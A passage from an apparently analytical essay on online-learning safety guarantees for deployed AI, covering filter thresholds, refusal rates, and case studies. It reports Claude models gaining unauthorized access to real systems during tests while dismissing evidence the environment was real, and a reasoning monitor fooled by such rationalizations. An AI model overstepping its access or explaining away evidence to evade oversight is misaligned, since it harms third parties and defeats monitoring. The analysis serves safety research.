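so with $\alpha=0.1$ a threshold that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If $S_t$ is always 0.5 and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the alternating system has an average loss of 0.09, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 has none. Its regret is therefore 900 over ten thousand rounds.

The slope of this loss is $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$ except at the kink, so a version of the update that moves the threshold itself is online gradient descent, and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ with a suitable step size. But low regret alone doesn't guarantee an error rate near $\alpha$. A learner whose threshold is always 0.01 too low errs in every round, yet over ten thousand rounds its regret is at most 90, which is less than $\sqrt T = 100$.

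Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, find that a stronger condition, low swap regret, closes this gap. Swap regret measures regret separately over the rounds in which the learner used each threshold. Under mild smoothness assumptions, it is low exactly when the error rate is right at each threshold. The alternating system does not meet this condition because its error rate is 0% at one threshold and 100% at the other. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives another sufficient condition, low regret after replacing the losses with linear approximations.

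Ramalingam and colleagues also extend the rule to groups of inputs, such as those in different languages. An overall error rate of 10% could mean that the system always fails for a tenth of its users. Their version keeps the total deviation within each group to order $\sqrt T$, even if the groups overlap.

The average error rate can meet the target even when the rate is too high in some periods. Bhatnagar and colleagues combine copies of gradient descent that start at different times and run for different lengths, which keeps regret near order $\sqrt k$ over every interval of $k$ rounds. But the error rate in a short period can still differ from the target.

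### From answer sets to filters

The same rule can control other kinds of harm. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replace the error indicator with any bounded loss $l_t$ and the level with a caution parameter $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\gamma(l_t-r).$$

Here $r$ is the target average loss. For a filter on a language model's outputs, $l_t$ could be 1 when the filter releases a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A higher $\theta_t$ would make the filter block more outputs.

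The theorem requires the most cautious setting to have a loss below $r$ and the least cautious one to have a loss above $r$. A filter that can block everything meets the first condition, but a system that must answer some requests may fail to meet it, since a shift could make every permitted answer harmful.

The second condition fails when few harmful outputs occur. Suppose $r=0.01$, $\gamma=0.005$ and the filter's useful settings span a range of length 1. After 100,000 requests with no harmful output, $\theta_t$ has fallen by 5, which puts it far below the fully open setting. More than 800 harmful outputs would then have to get through before the filter blocked anything. Keeping $\theta_t$ from falling below the fully open setting prevents this, as a cap on $\alpha_t$ does.

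The operator also has to decide whether to measure the error rate over all requests or only over those the system answers. This filter limits harmful releases as a share of all requests, including those it blocks. By that measure, a question-answering system that is wrong in 80% of its answers meets a 10% target if it answers one request in eight. Its readers probably care more about the error rate among the answers.

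Controlling that rate can require many refusals. Suppose a model would be wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of all requests, and the system answers a fraction $p$. If at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its answers are wrong, then $\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)$, because at worst the model would have been wrong on every request it refused. The system must therefore refuse at least

$$1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

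In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) uses this formula to check whether a target is realistic. A 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error when extracting names from news text, so it must refuse at least 15.6% of requests to meet a 10% target. A 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error must refuse at least 35.6%. Reaching these minimums requires a confidence score that ranks the worst outputs last.

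### Prompt and correct labels

The guarantee covers only the errors the operator records. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, a recorded rate of 10% means a true rate of 12.5%.

Late labels weaken the guarantee further. A delay of $k$ rounds can add as many as $k(1-\alpha)$ errors to the excess. For a service with 1,000 requests a day, a week's delay and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is up to 6,300 more errors, compared with an excess of 21 when labels are immediate.

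Labels for safety filters usually arrive late. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a periodic evaluation may find a problem only after days or weeks. Leong tried adapting without labels by weighting old examples more heavily if they resembled the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers the weights were useless, because the method separated old inputs from new ones perfectly and no old examples counted as similar. Compressing the input representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage under one kind of shift by 33 percentage points for the safety classifier Llama Guard and by 20.5 for ShieldGemma. But the method has no guarantee, and it often failed to restore the target coverage.

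Users can also supply labels by marking answers as good or bad. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, control the error rate among answers using only this feedback. From a bad rating for one answer, the learner can also infer the result for every other threshold that would have released that answer. With $H$ possible thresholds, this reduces the regret bound from order $\sqrt{TH\ln H}$ to $\sqrt{T\ln H}$, or by a factor of about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

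The number of wrong answers then exceeds the number allowed by the target share by at most order $\sqrt T$. Over ten thousand rounds, an excess of 100 would add one percentage point to the error rate if the system answered every request, and 20 points if it answered only 500. The method gives errors a fixed weight of $\sqrt T$ relative to refusals, so, as with the fixed penalties discussed earlier, the theory doesn't usefully limit how often the system refuses.

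Kotte proves that a stronger guarantee is impossible when labels exist only for released answers. In that setting, no method that ever answers can ensure with high probability that the error rate among its answers stays below the target at every moment under arbitrary shifts. Refused requests provide no evidence about whether answering has become safe again.

### Tests on language models

Opoku and Banahene had GPT-2, an older language model, continue 4,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and a classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. They grouped the prompts into four bands by toxicity and presented the bands in all 24 orders, so the risk changed abruptly three times per run. The system set an upper limit on the next toxicity score, and a score above that limit counted as an error. They repeated the test with another model and classifier, and ran a similar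 test in which the subject area changed, using exam questions from MMLU. The target error rate was 10%. The table gives error rates for the 150 rounds after each change. The last column shows their own method, which combines the update with weights on similar past prompts.

| Task | Fixed threshold | With the online update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| Toxicity, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4% | 9.2% |
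| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.7% | 9.8% |

On the GPT-2 task, the fixed threshold had an error rate of 13.3% over the whole run, while every method that updated online reached the target. The weights made little difference, and the bound on the long-run average is the same for any weights. In tests on simulated data, removing the update raised the post-shift error rate from 9.0% to 21.4%.

These results measure forecast accuracy more than harm prevention. Only 4.1% of GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5, so releasing every output would already have kept clearly toxic outputs below 10%. In the least toxic band, 90% of scores were below 0.004, so a score of 0.005 could count as an error there.

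A system can meet the target simply by intervening almost every time, as the exam questions show. The model answered only 60.5% of them correctly, so the upper limit on its risk was close to 1 in every subject. A system that intervenes when this limit exceeds 0.5 would have done so on at least 99.9% of questions.

Kotte compared a fixed threshold with an online update on tasks such as question answering and name extraction, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how many runs missed their target error rate:

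| Shift | Fixed threshold | Online update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later documents | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Up to three times as many hard cases | up to 56% | under 12% |
| A different dataset | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

In the last row, the target error rate was 10%, but the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%. No threshold could meet the target without refusing many requests, and the few runs that met it refused nearly everything. A monitor that also received labels for refused requests, and answered only when the evidence supported it, met the target in all 16 runs.

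But the update that Kotte prints moves the threshold in the wrong direction. When errors exceed the target, it lowers the confidence needed to answer, so the system answers more. If the experiments used this form, their results, good or bad, are not reliable evidence about adaptive conformal inference.

The model can also change while the questions stay similar. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, tested this with successive fine-tuned versions of a language model on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The system could refuse to answer, and the target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, with 80% confidence in each round. Their method estimates the next version's risk from past data and adds a margin for uncertainty, aiming to make each round safe rather than balance errors over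 time. It met the target over 200 simulated histories and had a lower error rate than Feldman and colleagues' rule. The guarantee is only asymptotic and requires a fallback policy whose risk is already known to be below the target.

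## Do the guarantees carry over to deployed AI systems?

Moving a threshold is a simple case of an outer loop, a small learner that adjusts a larger system without retraining it. For most deployed AI models, the bounds can apply only to such a loop, because the model itself is usually frozen, meaning that its mistakes don't change its weights. If a new limit makes the model's behavior unsafe in a fixed share of rounds, its total violation grows linearly with the number of rounds.

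The theorems still wouldn't apply if the model's weights were updated after every round, because losses aren't convex in a network's weights. For example, a small network that computes $\max(0,ax)+\max(0,bx)$ outputs $|x|$ with weights $(a,b)=(1,-1)$ and also with $(-1,1)$. The average of these weights is $(0,0)$, which makes the network always output 0. If the right answer is $|x|$, both original networks are perfect, but the averaged one is wrong for every nonzero $x$. If the loss were convex, the loss at the midpoint could be no greater than the average of the losses at the two original points.

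Choosing among frozen networks avoids the problem. If an operator flips a fair coin to send each request to network A or network B, the expected loss is the average of the two networks' losses, regardless of how each network works internally. Expected loss and expected constraint violation are therefore linear in the probabilities of choosing each network, so an operator with $N$ frozen networks can use the experts bound from earlier.

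### Ten frozen policies

Suppose a frozen language model has an output filter with ten settings, ranging from blocking everything to blocking nothing. For each request, the learner draws a setting at random according to its current weights. The loss is 1 if the filter blocks a harmless answer, and the violation is 1 if it releases a harmful one. With $\beta=2/3$, Sinha and Vaze's bounds over a million requests are about 11,500 for regret and 230 for violation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

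"Violation" now means the expected number of harmful releases. If the settings that would release a harmful output have a combined weight of 0.3, that round adds 0.3 to the total, although the filter either releases the output or doesn't. The operator also has to set negative constraint values to zero before averaging, so that a cautious policy's slack doesn't offset a harmful policy's excess.

The regret bound is less useful than it looks because it compares the learner only with settings that would never have released a harmful output. A setting that misses one harmful output per 100,000 requests on average has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million requests without a miss. The only always-safe setting is then likely to be the one that blocks everything, and a learner can match it by blocking everything too. Yu and colleagues call a comparator that must be safe in every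 round "rather restrictive".

The operator could instead treat each day as a round and require the share of harmful outputs to stay below a tolerance. Several useful settings might then be safe every day. But a year has only 365 rounds. If the share can exceed the tolerance by at most one percentage point, the violation bound for $\beta=1/2$ over a year is equivalent to 44 days at that maximum excess, and the regret bound is equivalent to 48 days of the largest possible loss. Because the constraint applies to the daily share, harmless outputs also offset harmful ones from the same day.

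The bounds also assume that the operator learns what all ten settings would have done. For a filter, one label per output is enough to determine this, provided that reviewers also label the outputs it blocked. If the settings are ten versions of an agent, however, the operator sees only what the chosen version did. The operator could run the other nine in a simulator, but they may behave differently outside it.

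Not knowing how long a deployment will last is a smaller problem, because Sarkar and Sinha's anytime algorithms don't need the length in advance. Frequent model releases matter more. Each new model brings ten new policies with no past data, so the learner has to start again. If the operator replaces the model every month, the violation bound for a million requests spread over a year rises from 230 to about 1,200.

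### A rulebook rewritten after training

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. It also changes some default behaviors, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

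When OpenAI updated its Model Spec, it said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec. Under a new rule, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. Users can now override the rule on controlling and communicating side effects, although this may change little in practice. The Spec's red lines stayed the same.

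The operator wrote the new limits itself, so it had the best possible information about this shift, and it could even postpone a change until a compliant model was ready. But a frozen model can't move into the new safe set. If a model answers a million requests a day and breaks a revised rule in one out of ten thousand, it commits 100 violations a day until a new model replaces it, or 3,000 in total if retraining takes a month. An outer loop could act sooner, for example by adding the new rule to the model's instructions or by filtering its outputs.

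The operator would still need a constraint function. The Spec is text, so someone has to build a grader that turns each response into a number, and the grader's mistakes become measurement noise. With this noise, an outer loop may be unable to keep both regret and hard violation sublinear, as the earlier noise result shows.

Refusing isn't an obvious fallback here. The new Spec criticizes models that follow instructions too literally and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model can therefore err by doing too little or too much, as with the window that has a lower and an upper limit.

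### A simulation that was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. Actions that would have been acceptable in the simulation were therefore harmful.

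A safe fallback has to work in the environment where the system runs. The models could have stopped, and one did as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real. In another incident, the model tried to abort its task, couldn't, and went on to break into real systems.

The timely feedback condition clearly failed. Runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and during that time the model received no signal that it had crossed a limit. Anthropic did not find one of the incidents, from January, until August. An outer loop that updated only on confirmed violations would have been unable to use that incident for about seven months.

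The models also didn't use the evidence they had. Anthropic replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. After the first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, caused by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. The theory assumes a learner that applies its update rule to whatever it observes, so it doesn't cover a system that explains away observations that conflict with its beliefs.

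Choosing among frozen models would have helped only partly. In a simulated replication of the most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Any mixture of the three would therefore take such actions in at least about 30% of runs, and common feasibility would require adding a policy that stops. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replication was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after saying so.

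OpenAI's rule on side effects suggests another response to this uncertainty. A model that treats side effects as real takes only actions that are safe both in an exercise and in a real situation, so it doesn't have to work out which one it is in. It may then fail some harmless exercises. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since an attack on the wrong target also does direct harm.

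### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company gave a chronology for April to June in a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) covers November.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Response |
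| --- | --- | --- |
| April 11 | 1 | Waymo begins its review on April 20 |
| April 19 | 5 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better ways to detect closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day, then updates the software |
| November 5 | 3 | California bars driverless freeway driving on November 11, and Waymo pauses it elsewhere |

Two conditions held. Waymo found out about its violations, and it had a fallback for this hazard, keeping its cars off freeways. The company still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets in November, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), though some trips may have taken longer. Waymo used a similar fallback for flooding. An NHTSA recall notice records that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix.

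The change was too abrupt for a small margin to cover, because a lane is open one moment and closed the next. Signs or cones marked the closures, so the cars could in principle have detected the limit before acting, but the software sometimes failed to recognize them and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the theory, a designer can replace several constraints with their maximum, but this helps only if the car can find an action that satisfies them all. The June update gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one, which leaves more time to correct a mistake.

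Resuming after a fix is another weak point, because updated software is a new policy and its predecessor's record is only indirect evidence about it. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, according to its filing, and three cars entered a closure a little over four months later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The department now wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them return. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect feedback with a person there to intervene.

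Staying off freeways doesn't protect against every hazard. In an earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo issued two more recalls days after the freeway ban, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the second was for cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

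### What a sublinear total permits

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for others like them and found none of similar severity. If each transcript were a round, $\sqrt T$ would be about 22,000, so the seven runs would be far below a $\sqrt T$ bound. Many of those transcripts came from tasks with little opportunity for such harm, but $\sqrt T$ is still about 375 for the roughly 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic selected for its first search because the models might have had internet access. The models did very well by this measure, yet Anthropic considers the incidents serious.

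Hard violation doesn't distinguish many small excesses from a few severe ones, so a bound of 230 also permits 230 worst-case violations. For ten policies, raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers the bound to about 2.3, but the regret bound then becomes linear and no longer guarantees performance. Even then, the violation bound can't rule out a single worst-case violation. Zhang and Mo similarly point out that an algorithm whose total violation stays below a constant can still miss a deadline.

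Violations can also cluster when the limit changes. In the Waymo chronology, 15 of the 16 entries fell on three days. Cars with the same software made similar mistakes at about the same time, before the company could respond. The theory assumes feedback after each action, but a fleet takes many actions before any feedback arrives. If 1,000 copies of a system act in each round, a bound equivalent to 230 rounds of maximum violation allows 230,000 harmful actions.

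A low average can hide a high risk for a particular group. At a steady half a million trips a week, the 16 entries would come to roughly one per million trips, and Waymo claims an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. But construction workers are the people most exposed to a car in a closed lane, and children are especially exposed to one that passes a stopped school bus. California's regulator based its decision on repeated entries into zones where people were working, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the November closure incident and no vehicles collided.

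In the filter example, the bound on total violations allows all of them to fall on one small group. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests come from speakers of one language. All 230 expected violations could be among these requests, a rate of 23%. A separate learner for this group would lower the bound to 23, or 2.3%. But if every group of 1,000 requests had its own learner, the bounds would add up to 23,000. Each learner has to make its own mistakes, so protecting small groups this way weakens the overall guarantee.

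### Violations nobody records

Since an outer loop responds only to recorded violations, it may favor policies whose violations are hard to detect. Suppose policy A does harm in 1% of rounds and reviewers notice every case, while policy B does harm in 3% of rounds and reviewers notice a tenth of the cases. The recorded rates are then 1% for A and 0.3% for B. If the policies are otherwise equally useful, the learner moves its weight from A to B, which triples the actual rate of harm.

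Something similar could happen with monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested one on transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor caught two but would have missed the most serious one, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Models that rationalize convincingly would then have cleaner records than models that don't.

More thorough searches help, but rare violations are still difficult to find. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts. An automated scan checked them for signs such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. A harmful run without any of those signs would not have reached Claude.

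Random audits don't rely on particular signs, and an operator can scale up what they find to estimate the total. But they work badly for rare events. Even if reviewers had examined a random 1% of those transcripts perfectly, they would have had a 93% chance of finding none of the seven runs. An outer loop would then have received no signal that anything was wrong.

### Attackers who adapt

Worst-case bounds have an advantage against attackers. The experts bound holds even if an attacker knows the algorithm and its current weights, as long as the attacker can't predict the random draw. A filter tuned on last month's attacks has no such guarantee against someone who studies it and designs a new attack.

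The bound limits the number of successful attacks, but one may be enough, because blocking later requests doesn't undo the harm once an attacker has the information they want. Suppose a permissive setting that would release this information has a weight of 0.1. If the operator draws a new setting for each request, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. Drawing one setting per user and keeping it lowers that probability to 10%, but an attacker could open more accounts.

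An attacker may also find a method that works against every setting except the one that blocks everything. The learner then has to choose between allowing further violations and shutting down the service. Adding more settings doesn't help if they all depend on the same flawed classifier.

If the learner relies on user reports, attackers can also manipulate this feedback by reporting harmless answers as harmful, which raises the penalty on every filter setting that allows those answers. Under hard violation, later good behavior never cancels these false reports, so a large enough campaign could push the filter towards blocking everything. Checking the reports first would prevent this, but the delay would leave the learner exposed to real attacks for longer.

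### An outer loop that writes its own rules

The earlier experiments on language models mostly adjusted a threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, designed a loop that also changes the safety rules during use. A robot working at a table follows these steps:

1. A small neural network looks at the task and a description of the scene, and picks the relevant rules from a library of written safety rules. Moving a liquid calls for extra care near electronics, for example.
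2. A model that handles text and images plans the robot's actions under those rules.
3. Another model, the Safety Inspector, approves the plan or returns a corrected list of rules for a new attempt. After three rejections, the robot asks a human for help.
4. A reviewer model checks the Inspector's corrections. Approved corrections become training data for the rule selector and the Inspector, and any new rules join the library.

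The Inspector acts before the robot moves, so the system can learn from a dangerous plan without carrying it out. This is a major improvement over basic online learning, where feedback comes only after the action. The library of rules only grows, but the selector can learn to stop applying a rule in some scenes, so the system can handle a safe set that moves, not only one that shrinks.

The weak point is that one model's judgment replaces the true constraint. Suppose the Inspector wrongly approves 5% of unsafe plans, independently each time. If the planner keeps proposing unsafe plans, there is a 14% chance that the Inspector approves one within three attempts. If that happens, the robot carries out the plan and the loop records no violation. The reviewer can't correct this if it has the same blind spots as the Inspector. The regret and violation theorems don't cover the training either,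 because both the selector and the Inspector are neural networks. An operator who wanted a bound could freeze several versions of the Inspector and choose among them using independent reports of harm.

The driving agent in Tomashevskiy's experiments also keeps learning during use by updating its forecasts of traffic conditions. Tomashevskiy describes these updates as driven by regret, but uses the term for the distance between the forecast and the actual conditions. A low value shows that the forecasts are accurate, but doesn't bound lost performance or unsafe actions.

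### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

The argument for worst-case bounds is that the three shifts had so little in common. It is hard to imagine a probability model that would have covered a rewritten rulebook, a misconfigured network and a closed lane. Testing before release also depends on anticipating the problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests hadn't included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within its scope. An outer loop with a worst-case bound requires neither a forecast nor an understanding of the model's internals. Its guarantee can be useful when a harm is frequent, visible and repairable; for example, an operator might well accept 230 mildly offensive answers in a million.

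The case against applying these guarantees to deployed systems is that "worst case" covers only what can happen inside the mathematical model. The adversary can choose any sequence of limits, but it can't disable the fallback, hide violations or let one action cause unlimited damage. A shift in a real deployment can do all three. The learner also needs violations to learn from, and even one is unacceptable when the harm is catastrophic. This objection seems decisive if the catastrophe is the only thing the operator measures.

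The bounds become more useful if a lesser violation usually precedes a catastrophe. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone gives the same warning as one that does, with far less harm. For software agents, an attempted attack that a monitor blocks could serve the same purpose, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in the incidents. If an outer loop keeps the expected number of such warning events below 230, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the overall chance of a catastrophe is at most 2.3%. If a shift raises the chance per event to 1 in 100, the same bound on warning events allows up to 2.3 expected catastrophes.

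An operator therefore also has to limit the damage a single violation can cause. Restricting what the system can reach does this, but an outer loop doesn't. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.
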